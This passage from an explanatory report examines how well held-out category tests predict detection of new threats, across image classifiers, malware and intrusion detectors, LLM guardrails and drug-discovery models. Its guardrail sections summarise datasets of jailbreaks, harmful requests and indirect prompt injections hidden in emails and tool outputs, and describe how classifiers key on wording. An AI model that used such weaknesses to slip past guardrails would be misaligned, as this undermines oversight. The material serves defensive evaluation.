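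| TinyImageNet (varied objects) | 20 | 180 | 57.35% | 0.830 |

The benchmark with the highest openness, CIFAR+50, was easier than CIFAR-10, which has one of the lowest. In CIFAR+50 the classifier had to tell animals from vehicles, while in CIFAR-10 it might have to reject cats after training on dogs. The two tests also differ in their number of known classes. But CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have the same four known classes, and going from 10 unknown classes to 50 lowered the AUROC by only 0.014.

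### Choosing unknowns by their similarity

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Its largest part uses the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as the known set and takes unknowns from about 10,000 further classes in a larger version of ImageNet. The database arranges its classes in a tree, so that "elephant" comes under "placental", then "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". The distance between two classes is the number of steps between them along the tree. The researchers ranked the candidates by their total distance to all 1,000 known classes, then took 1,000 distant classes as the easy unknowns and 1,000 close ones as the hard unknowns.

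For birds, the researchers used labels that describe each photograph by 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They compared species by how often each attribute appears in them, and counted unknown species as hard if they share many attributes with a known species. They divided a collection of aircraft photographs in a similar way. In the table, the hard column for birds and aircraft includes unknowns of medium difficulty.

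| Dataset | Known classes | AUROC, easy unknowns | AUROC, hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.787 | 0.728 |

The easy and hard ImageNet tests have the same number of classes and therefore the same openness, 18%, but their AUROCs differ by 0.059. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, openness rose from 18% to 59%, but performance fell by only about 0.6 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the effect of choosing unknown classes similar to the known ones.

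*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar inputs, makes a related distinction between near and far unknowns. Near unknowns show new kinds of object in much the same style as the training images, while far unknowns also differ obviously in style. For a system trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the near unknowns are other small photographs of objects, and the far unknowns include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures. Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 of the near images because they showed CIFAR-10 classes.

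Far unknowns can be much easier to detect than near ones. On ImageNet, a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training data had an AUROC of 0.808 for near unknowns and 0.980 for far ones. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the same method scored 0.799 for near unknowns and 0.822 for far ones, and a standard method based on the classifier's confidence scored slightly lower on far unknowns (0.776) than on near ones (0.801). An image that looks very unusual to a person may not get an unusual score from the system. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so small differences between these scores mean little.

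Similarity makes the test easier when a detector only has to flag threats, as it did with the malware families that generate similar domain names. A set of similar categories could therefore make an open-set test hard but a flagging test easy.

### Which categories reach the test

A tester can withhold only categories that are in the dataset, and those are not a representative sample of threats. Researchers leave out categories with too few examples to score. Patel and colleagues used only families with 10,000 files available. The network study, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, excluded the tiny infiltration and Heartbleed families, so nobody knows how well its detectors would have caught them. But it also reports averages without the two smallest families it did test, botnet traffic and web attacks, and averages that weight each family by its number of test flows.

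| Average detection of withheld families | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six families, weighted equally | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Four largest families, weighted equally | 76.0% | 53.0% | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| All six families, weighted by size | 85.1% | 70.0% | 37.0% | 37.1% |

Dropping the small families raised the average for three detectors and barely changed it for the random forest. Weighting by size raised all four averages, mainly because the tree-based detectors caught nearly all of the two largest families and every detector caught all of the withheld DDoS traffic. The same XGBoost results average 40%, 53% or 70%, depending on the rule for small families.

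Testers also can't withhold a threat that nobody has noticed and named, which probably makes scores too high. Patel and colleagues took their family names from AVClass, a tool that derives names from antivirus verdicts, so malware that every product had missed could not be in any of the 184 families. For Joyce and colleagues' classifier, files that antivirus products had initially missed were much harder to detect than files from new families.

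Researchers may also favour categories that suit their method. Yang and colleagues complain that developers of some methods report results only on datasets where those methods do well. They also note criticism that early benchmarks often used easy unknowns, which a system could spot from superficial differences in style. This kind of selection raises scores even when it is unintentional, as when a researcher tries several datasets and publishes the clearest results.

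Some researchers deliberately withhold categories that are very different from the rest. In *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry*, Redino, Nandakumar and colleagues (2022) tested a system from the consulting firm Deloitte that first looks for unusual network traffic and then judges whether an attack is of a new type. They withheld attacks that were "tactically and technically different" from the training attacks, so that a variant of a known attack would not count as new. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the attacks easier to recognise as new. In a test that only required the system to flag attacks, the same choice would probably lower the score.

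Even with this rule, the results depended heavily on which attack was missing. The part of the system that identifies new types recognised 92% of attacks labelled "interrogation" but only 29% of those by infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other data. It averaged 65% across nine types. The full system averaged 93% in tests without Deloitte's own malware data and 63% in tests with it. The researchers observe that performance drops as the number of attack types grows. They also chose the system's input features by how well those features performed on a withheld attack type, which may have inflated the scores.

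### Where one category ends

The larger a category is, the more related material a tester removes with it. Fomin's malicious-prompt classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under random splits, which fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld one dataset at a time. Withholding whole categories, each made up of several datasets, lowered it by another 2.8 percentage points. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on each category.

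| Category | One dataset withheld at a time | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Only the scores for harmful requests changed much. The two datasets in that category, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce similar activations inside the language model, so the classifier could learn from one when Fomin withheld only the other, but not when Fomin withheld both. In the jailbreak and injection categories, training on one dataset seems to have helped little with the others. The classifier even did 9.9 points better on LLMail, a set of injections hidden in emails, after Fomin removed the other two injection datasets from training.

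Datasets in the same category also differed in difficulty. With one dataset withheld at a time, the classifier caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a gap much like the one that David and colleagues found. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, in which the injection arrives in the output of a software tool, but its accuracy on BIPIA, another injection dataset, was 63%. Scores varied more within these categories than between them. A tester with only one dataset of harmful requests would therefore reach a very different conclusion about how easy withheld requests are to catch depending on whether it was AdvBench or HarmBench.

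The hard datasets also differed between models. A classifier that read the activations of Qwen-3.5-2B, a smaller language model, caught none of the attacks in InjecAgent. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same malware families were hard for quite different detectors. A tester therefore cannot assume that a category easy for one system will be easy for another.

The way threats are divided into categories affects the average score even when detection stays the same. In the invented guardrail example, the detection rates were 88% for fraud, 81% for malware, 74% for harassment and 17% for weapons, with an average of 65%. Suppose the company splits fraud into bank fraud, romance scams and identity theft, and the guardrail catches 88% of each when it is withheld. The average over the six categories is then 73%. If the company instead splits weapons into three categories at 17%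 each, the average is 49%. In practice, splitting would often raise the detection rates too, because when one of the new categories was withheld, the closely related ones would remain in the training data.

There is no neutral way to divide attacks into categories. Fomin merged two datasets of attempts to extract a password because both used the same instructions and had the same goal. The network study grouped password attacks on two services into one family, "brute force", but kept DoS and DDoS separate. Each decision is reasonable, but another researcher could reasonably choose differently and get a different average from the same data.

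### A new dataset also brings a new format

Treating each dataset as a category creates another problem, because the datasets' prompts differ in format as well as content. Each LLMail prompt is laid out as an email, with a subject and a body. InjecAgent prompts include descriptions of software tools and a conversation in which the model has already used one. Prompts in the password datasets begin with an instruction to keep a secret. When a tester withholds one of these datasets, the detector loses its examples of both the attack and the format. A low score could mean that it failed to recognise the attack, that it relied on familiar formatting, or both.

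In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate form from content. They trained classifiers on language models' internal activations, each using one dataset of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same datasets but often fell sharply on malicious prompts from other datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on malicious prompts from BeaverTails detected 29.0% of HarmBench prompts and 41.7% of AdvBench prompts. One trained on ForbiddenQuestions detected 7.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

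To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier that responded to meaning should have accepted the rewritten prompts. The one trained on AdvBench prompts with Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 20.6% of them. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts to change their structure, the classifier accepted 96.0%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

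Much of the drop on a new dataset can therefore come from a change of wording, even when the harm is familiar. The size of this effect depends on the other training data. Fomin's classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench without training on it, more than twice the best result Wang and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different classifiers, but Fomin also trained on many more datasets, including HarmBench.

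Removing the clues to a prompt's source after training is difficult. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the model's activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 21.4 points, but accuracy on InjecAgent fell by 34.4, and overall accuracy dropped slightly. The signals for source and for harm apparently overlap. A better approach is to build the test so that format doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful, by including harmful and harmless examples in every format and drawing the withheld category from several sources.

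### Letting outsiders choose

DARPA tried to keep developers from influencing the choice of unknowns at all. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), it criticised existing research in which developers also invented the novelties for testing their solutions, and it asked for changes that developers could not easily predict. According to Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, the programme ran from 2019 to 2023, with ten teams designing AI agents and six evaluating them. A firewall between the two groups kept the changes secret, and every agent had to work in several domains so that its designers could not tailor it to one.

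The evaluators sorted their changes into eight types. In chess, for example, an opponent might adopt a new opening, rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return to the board after a delay. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes the Monopoly evaluators' library of about 45 to 50 changes. The evaluators occasionally released a few previously used changes to help the developers improve, and kept the rest hidden for later evaluations. They also expected developers not to exploit accidental clues in the software that might reveal a change. Public leave-one-category-out tests lack these protections.

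The programme also tried to measure how difficult a change would be for an AI system, with less success. The Monopoly evaluation labelled changes as easy, medium or hard. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* reports how often the Monopoly agent described earlier won after each kind of change, compared with 76% before any change.

| What changed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
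|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of things in the game | 71% | 65% | 29% |
| Attributes of things | 70% | 94% | 62% |
| How the game represents things | 75% | 78% | 82% |

The difficulty labels matched the results only for changes to classes. For changes to representation, the agent won most often after the "hard" ones. Difficulty also depended on the agent. After hard changes to classes, the best competing agent won 43% of its games, compared with this agent's 29%, although the competitor had been the weaker player before any change.

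Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities. They also found that some agents coped without adapting, because their approach did not rely on whatever had changed. Secrecy made the results hard for peer reviewers to verify, but Holder and colleagues consider it essential for building agents that can handle the unexpected.

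Builders of threat detectors should have outsiders choose the withheld categories and keep them secret until the test. This stops developers from picking convenient categories or tuning a detector to them. The outsiders still have to decide what counts as a new category, though, and SAIL-ON's evaluators could test only changes they had thought of.

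## Whether the model has already met the withheld category

Even when outsiders choose a category and keep it secret, the model under test may already have a lot of information about it. The training data may still contain close relatives of the category under other names, or copies of published test prompts. Pretraining, the broad first stage of training on very large general datasets, may have covered the category. The test itself may also describe it.

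A random forest trained from scratch on network traffic can learn about a withheld attack only from related attacks in its training set. Most guardrails and image classifiers start from a pretrained model, so removing a category from the last stage of their training removes only part of what they learn about it.

### Test classes in the pretraining data

A typical zero-shot image classifier of the 2010s had two parts. A pretrained network turned each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a smaller model learned to match those features to descriptions of classes. Researchers withheld the test classes from the smaller model, but they usually used a network that someone else had already trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes.

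*Zero-Shot Learning* pointed out in 2017 that those 1,000 ImageNet classes included many of the supposedly unseen ones. In Lampert and colleagues' collection of 50 kinds of animal, six of the ten test classes were on the ImageNet list, among them the leopard, the pig and the giant panda. Every method did better on the overlapping classes than on the rest. The researchers made corrected splits in which no test class was on the list, and ran 13 methods on both the original and corrected splits. The averages below are calculated from their published results.

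| Dataset | Old test classes also in pretraining | Average accuracy, old split | Average accuracy, corrected split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6 of 10 | 69.8% | 53.3% |
| Birds | 1 of 50 | 45.3% | 44.5% |
| Scenes | 6 of 72 | 49.9% | 48.1% |
| Mixed objects | 7 of 12 | 31.4% | 32.0% |

All 13 methods lost between 9 and 28 percentage points of accuracy on the animals. Accuracy changed little on the birds and scenes, which had little overlap. The mixed objects had as much overlap as the animals, yet nine of the 13 methods scored higher on them after the correction. The corrected splits use different test classes, which may be easier or harder for other reasons, so the 16-point drop on the animals is only a rough measure of how much the overlap had helped.

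The same evaluation also compared two sets of features on the same test classes. One method had scored 62.8% on the scenes with features from a network trained on photographs of places, which shared classes with the test. With ImageNet features it scored 59.1%. The places network may also have been better at scenes in general, but the researchers expected the shared classes to help.

*Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) notes that almost all earlier methods had used the older splits. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports accuracies of 85.81% on the old animal split and 88.5% on random splits of the scenes, but describes these results as "inconclusive in the strictest definition of zero-shot learning". The corrected splits later needed a fix as well, although the project page for *Zero-Shot Learning*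 reports no significant change in performance. The corrected splits also keep only the classes on the ImageNet list out of the test set, so close relatives of a test class can still be in the pretraining data.

### Scoring seen and unseen classes together

The older tests gave away something else. They let the system choose only among the unseen classes, which amounts to telling it that every image shows something new. *Zero-Shot Learning* therefore also ran the generalised form of the test, with all the classes as possible answers, and combined each method's accuracy on seen and unseen classes in a harmonic mean:

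*H* = 2 × (seen accuracy) × (unseen accuracy) / (seen accuracy + unseen accuracy).

A method called ALE identified 59.9% of the unseen animals when it had only the ten unseen classes to choose from. With all 50 classes available, it identified 16.8% of the unseen animals and 76.1% of the seen ones, so

*H* = 2 × 76.1 × 16.8 / (76.1 + 16.8) = 27.5%.

ALE's ordinary average would be 46.5%. Another method, DAP, got 88.7% of the seen animals right and none of the unseen ones. Its ordinary average of 44.4% is close to ALE's, but its harmonic mean is zero. These methods mostly failed by giving a new animal the name of a familiar one, a pattern that *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) also describes. A detector that only has to flag threats can give a new threat the name of a familiar one and still flag it.

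Even in this stricter test, the system receives a description of each unseen class, such as a list of 85 attributes for each animal. Nobody can write such a description of a threat before someone has noticed it.

### How often the model met a concept

Newer image classifiers, such as the widely used CLIP, need no separate list of attributes. CLIP trains on millions of captioned images from the web, and can then sort images into any set of classes given only the class names. Researchers also call this zero-shot, although the pretraining data may contain thousands of captioned pictures of a "new" class.

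Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much this matters. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurred in five pretraining datasets. An image counted only if its caption contained the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. For the CLIP models, the relationship was roughly

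accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of pretraining examples),

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same amount of accuracy. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds five points, the next five points take another 9,000 examples.

Frequent concepts might simply have more pretraining images that resemble the test images. To check this, the researchers used a model trained on a collection of 200 million images minus the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Removing those images lowered accuracy substantially, but frequency still predicted which concepts the model handled well. The trend also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

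More than two-thirds of the concepts made up a negligible share of the pretraining data, and mostly the same ones were rare in every dataset. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on these images than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for more capable models. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a wormsnake would be hard to tell from other snakes no matter how many pictures a model had seen.

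Later work points the same way. *ViLU* (2025) trained a model to predict when an image classifier would be wrong and tested it on 12 datasets. It compared training on 12 million general web images with training on images of the test classes. The average false-positive rate, measured at a 95% true-positive rate, fell from 68.6% to 63.1% when the training covered the test classes. It rose on a few datasets, including from 58.1% to 72.1% on one of pets. The training images of the test classes also came from the same collections as the test images, so familiar style may account for some of the improvement. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) suggests that narrow coverage of concepts is one reason a model trained on 30 million images performs worse than rivals trained on billions, but does not test this.

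A logarithm is undefined at zero, so this trend cannot predict accuracy on a concept that never occurred in pretraining. The trend shows that a model can score well on a withheld class because it saw that class often in pretraining, and that classes from standard benchmarks are more likely to be common than classes picked from everything in the world.

### Four topics removed from a guardrail

The same question arises for guardrails. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) introduced LEG, a small guardrail built on the pretrained language model DeBERTa. LEG classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind its decision. One of the datasets they used, WildGuardMix, labels each harmful prompt with a topic such as cyberattacks or hate speech. Islam and Surdeanu removed every training prompt on four randomly chosen topics, retrained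 LEG, and compared it with a version trained on all the prompts.

They report F1 scores, which here combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful) with recall (the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Only harmful prompts have topic labels. If each score covers just the prompts on one topic, there are no harmless prompts to flag by mistake, so precision is always 1 and recall equals F1 / (2 − F1). The detection rates in the table are calculated on that assumption.

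| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed | Implied detection rate, in training | Implied detection rate, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |

Three topics were almost unaffected. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG has learned general signs of unsafe behaviour and does not depend on words specific to each topic. They call the copyright score, an F1 of 62.2, "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, but it probably means that LEG missed more than half of the copyright requests.

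The result for false information is weak evidence of generalisation. The removed topic was "disseminating false or misleading information, encouraging disinformation campaigns", but another topic, "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", stayed in training. A request for a fake news story could belong to either, so LEG probably trained on many prompts similar to those in the test. A fairer test would have removed both topics.

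Fraud and violence had no such close match among the topics still in training, but some of those topics were related. They included cyberattacks, hate speech and the leaking of private information, all of which involve hurting or deceiving someone. Copyright was different. A request for the full text of a novel resembles an ordinary request for text, and it is a violation only because of a legal rule about who owns the novel. LEG may do well on future harms if they are related to topics in training, as fraud and violence were, but it may not if they resemble copyright. Four topics are too few to show which is more likely.

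The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Removing four topics changes the mix of safe and unsafe prompts in training, which could make a guardrail more or less likely to flag any prompt. A detection rate of 100% on violence would mean less if the retrained version also flagged more harmless prompts.

### Removing a category from the list

Many newer guardrails take a written policy as input along with each prompt. The policy lists and defines the forbidden categories, so a tester can withhold a category by deleting it from the policy, without retraining the guardrail.

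Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, built a test this way for a guardrail that reads both text and images. They randomly removed half of the categories from a policy and gave models unsafe content from all the original categories. For each item, a model had to decide whether any remaining category fitted and, if none did, propose a name for the missing one. The proposed name scored points for being close in meaning to any of several synonyms for the real one. When people judged which of two names was better, they agreed with this scoring more than 80% of the time.

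ProGuard's larger version detected missing categories with F1 scores of 57 to 68 across seven benchmarks. Two general-purpose models scored lower, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 15 to 43 and GPT-4o-mini at 32 to 57, because they tended to force unsafe content into one of the remaining categories. All the models had more difficulty naming the missing category, and ProGuard averaged between 6 and 33 out of 100 on this task, depending on the benchmark.

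The scores for noticing need a baseline. If half of the items belonged to removed categories, a model that always answered "not on the list" would be right half the time and miss nothing, which gives an F1 of 67. The baseline depends on the actual proportion, but ProGuard's scores are not clearly above it.

ProGuard had also trained on the supposedly missing harms. During training, Yu and colleagues randomly deleted categories from the policy but kept the examples that belonged to them, and rewarded the model for inferring the deleted category's name. This trained the model to recognise gaps in a list using kinds of content that were already in its training data. That skill would help a company whose policy hasn't been updated to cover known harms, but it isn't evidence that the model would recognise a harm missing from both the policy and its training data.

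### Policies a guardrail has not trained on

A tester can instead give a guardrail a written policy it has never trained on. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested five guardrails on a general safety policy and a financial services policy, which forbids things like biased treatment of financial products and disclosure of confidential information. They ran the same tests on the general-purpose chat model each guardrail was built from. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a prompt breaks the policy.

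| Model family | Guardrail, general policy | Guardrail, financial policy | Chat model, general policy | Chat model, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite, 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

All five guardrails did worse on the financial policy, and four did worse on it than the chat models they came from. The larger Llama guardrail caught 55% of the financial violations, compared with 83% for its chat model. Liu and colleagues conclude that guardrails overfit the policies they train on. The financial prompts may be harder in general, but that cannot fully explain the drop, since most of the chat models' scores fell little or not at all.

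Misses were most common for the policies least like the familiar ones. Across seven models, including two that Liu and colleagues trained, the miss rate averaged 57% for impartiality in financial services and 54% for confidential disclosures, but 17% for personal information, which general safety policies also cover.

These results suggest that pretraining doesn't always inflate scores on withheld categories. The guardrails presumably started with their chat models' knowledge of finance, but training on a narrow policy seems to have stopped them from using it. Testing the chat model on a withheld category is still a useful check, because it shows how much the model can detect without guardrail training. If the chat model already catches 83% of the examples, a high score for the finished guardrail is weak evidence of what it learned from that training.

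### Published test prompts

Removing a category from one dataset can leave copies of its prompts in others. Islam and Surdeanu compared each test prompt with every training prompt from a different dataset, measuring overlap as the number of distinct words two prompts share divided by the number that appear in either. Most test prompts had low overlap with anything in training, but 10.2% of the test prompts in AEGIS2.0, another safety dataset, had an overlap of at least 0.9 with a prompt in the WildGuardMix training set.

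Developers who train on large mixtures of public data may include published test prompts without noticing. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrails on public prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. A version of Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

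Young tested new prompts, not new categories of harm, so the test doesn't directly measure how guardrails handle unseen categories. It also doesn't prove that the guardrails had trained on the public prompts, as Young acknowledges. Young wrote the new prompts to be less explicit than the public ones, which would make them harder for any guardrail. Nearly all of them were harmful, whereas the public set included hundreds of harmless prompts, and a guardrail that rarely flags anything scores much higher on a set with many harmless prompts. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. Even so, a 57-point drop is a good reason not to rely on scores from public prompts alone, including public prompts from a withheld category.

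### What a language model has read

A language model's pretraining data cover practically every known kind of harm, in sources that include news reports about fraud, court judgments, security manuals and the rules of websites that ban harassment. Removing all the fraud examples from its later guardrail training doesn't remove what it learned about fraud in pretraining, whereas its pretraining data may contain nothing about a harm that first appears next year.

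A held-out category test of such a guardrail therefore measures how well it detects harms that appear in its pretraining data but not in its labelled examples. A future harm may be missing from both, so the test is likely to overstate performance on new harms. Testing more known categories does not help, because the pretraining data covers all of them. The problem would remain even if the known harms were a fair sample of all harms, because the guardrail would still have an advantage on them that it lacks on new ones.

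The size of the advantage is uncertain. The work on CLIP suggests it could be considerable for images, but mentions of a type of harm in a model's training text are harder to count than pictures of eggnog. LEG's result on copyright also shows that such mentions are not enough. DeBERTa's pretraining text surely mentioned copyright many times, yet LEG missed most of the violations when it had no labelled examples. Perhaps the model had learned what copyright was, but nothing in its training had led it to classify a breach as unsafe.

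### New harms built from familiar parts

Defenders of these tests can reply that new harms are rarely entirely new. A scam that uses a cloned voice combines an old fraud with speech synthesis, and a guardrail trained on text about both might detect the combination. If so, that training will also help against future threats, and a test that excluded it would underestimate the guardrail's performance on them.

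*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers looked for photographs whose objects had all appeared in a CLIP model's pretraining data, but never all together. The models found the right image for a caption about as well with these new combinations as with familiar ones. They did slightly worse at finding the right caption for an image.

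Performance on a combination depended on how often the model had seen each object separately. The researchers summarised this with the geometric mean of the counts. For two objects with counts *f*₁ and *f*₂, it is

√(*f*₁ × *f*₂).

If one object was seen a million times and another 100 times, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000, the same as for two objects seen 10,000 times each. The ordinary average would be about 500,000. A rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean much more than the ordinary average, even when the other object is very common.

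This supports the reply for threats whose parts are all well known. It doesn't support it for threats with a new part, such as a technology that did not exist when the model was trained, because Wiedemer and colleagues included only objects that each model had seen at least once. Harm can also come from combining harmless parts, as when the answers to a series of innocent questions add up to a harmful plan, whereas a photograph of a dog and a bicycle contains both objects however they are arranged. The parts of a copyright violation are also familiar.

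A tester can use this distinction by withholding combinations as well as categories. For example, they could train a guardrail on fraud and on medical questions but not on medical fraud. That test would be a reasonable proxy for new threats that combine familiar elements, which may well be the majority, but it would provide little evidence about other new threats.

### Ways to withhold more

One remedy is to invent categories that no one could have written about. Liu and colleagues did this for training. They had a language model edit the written policy so that some previously acceptable prompts broke it, sometimes by adding a new forbidden category, and they also deleted categories at random. Compared with ordinary training on the same source data, this raised a small Llama model's detection of financial violations from 55% to 78% and its F1 from 0.71 to 0.83. The edits alone made the model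 flag everything, so the deletions were necessary. A small Gemma model's F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.80, but the original chat model had scored 0.81 without any guardrail training.

Invented categories are useful for testing because the model cannot have read about them by name. But the person or language model inventing them will probably rearrange known ideas, a limit that also applied to the hidden changes SAIL-ON's evaluators devised. The guardrail also has to be told the rule, because it has no way to infer an arbitrary ban. The test then measures how well the guardrail follows a new written policy. That ability is useful once someone has identified a threat, but it does not replace catching the threat before then.

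A more direct approach is to filter the category out of the pretraining data and train the whole model again. The experiment on 200 million images comes closest, but it removed only the images most similar to the test sets, not every image of the test concepts. Removing a whole concept is difficult. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5% to 36% of image-caption pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image had no detected concept in common, so a filter that searched only the captions would miss many of the images. A text filter for fraud would have to find discussions that never use the word, without deleting so much about money and trust that the model became worse overall. Leave-one-category-out would also need a separate pretraining run for each category. That is affordable only for small models, and their results might not hold for large ones.

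The cleanest option is to test on harms that first appeared after the model's training cut-off, the date of its latest training data, because that data cannot include reports of them. The cut-off has to cover everything that shaped the guardrail, including its base model, any later updates and other models that supplied training data. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote the word labels for LEG, and a more recent model in that role could introduce information about later events. Testers also need to check that nobody described the harm before the cut-off, because researchers often publish an attack before criminals use it. Few harms will pass all these checks, and each one becomes useless for testing a newer model once it appears in that model's training data.

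## How results compare with threats that arrived later

The most direct check on a held-out category test is to record its score, wait for new categories to appear, and measure how well the system handles them. Drug researchers have come closest to this, because companies keep dated records of the compounds they test and can compare an early estimate with later results.

### Estimates and outcomes in drug discovery

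Chemists train models to predict a compound's biological activity from its structure, which helps them decide what to make next. Many of their datasets contain only a few series of closely related compounds. A random split puts members of the same series in both the training and test sets, so the score is little evidence of how well the model works on other compounds. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that some researchers responded by holding out entire structural classes, the chemical counterpart of leave-one-category-out.

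Sheridan (2013) compared three ways of choosing test compounds with prospective prediction, in which a model makes its predictions before anyone has measured the compounds. Random selection made the model look too good, and one method that left out whole classes of compounds made it look too bad. A time-ordered split came closest to the prospective results. If threat detectors behaved the same way, they would probably do better against future threats than their scores on withheld categories suggest.

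Later studies agree with Sheridan about random splits but disagree about withheld classes. Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPD*, examined 138 projects at the drug company Novartis, using the newest 20% of each project's compounds to stand in for future ones. Random splits usually overestimated the AUROC on these newer compounds, while testing on the compounds with the fewest close relatives in the dataset usually underestimated it. In some projects, though, both estimates were too high, even where the model did reasonably well on the newer compounds. The average of the two estimates tended to be closer than either alone, but Landrum and colleagues did not pursue it because it had no statistical justification.

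*Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance* (Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira, 2026) used 15 datasets from another drug company, Merck, each with a reserved set of compounds that Merck tested later. The study grouped the earlier compounds into ten clusters by similarity and withheld whole clusters. Its main measure was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 when the model puts the compounds in exactly the right order. With the two best clustering methods, the score on withheld clusters was typically only about 0.02 higher than the score on later compounds. The match was close because the withheld clusters were at least as different from the training compounds as the later compounds were.

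Even so, the estimate was off by more than 0.10 in 7 of the 15 datasets. It was too high in some and too low in others, so the errors largely cancelled out across datasets. A company with only one dataset cannot rely on this cancellation, and neither can a builder with only one collection of threats.

Almendra and Falcao (2026), in *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, got a much worse result with models that classified compounds in 14 public datasets as active or inactive. They tested the models on randomly chosen compounds and on compounds from later years. They then repeated both tests without any compound whose similarity to a training compound was 0.60 or more, where 1 means the two share all recorded structural features. The scores in the table are Matthews correlation coefficients, for which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

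| Test compounds | Typical similarity to nearest training compound | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Random, close relatives removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Later years | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Later years, close relatives removed | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Removing close relatives made the random test harder, but its score of 0.48 still greatly overestimated performance on later years, which was 0.19. Almendra and Falcao conclude that unfamiliar structures alone do not account for the drop over time. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because the later compounds were much less similar to the training compounds than the filtered random ones were. A stricter filter might have closed more of the gap.

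The source of the data probably explains part of the disagreement. Within a company project, chemists design new compounds using what they learned from earlier ones, a pattern that Landrum and colleagues call "continuity of design". Public datasets combine publications from many research groups, so a later compound may have no connection to an earlier one. Withholding a whole class can be too harsh a test for company data and too lenient for public data. A tester can't predict the direction of the error without knowing how much the new cases will differ from the old ones.

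### Why opponents make a difference

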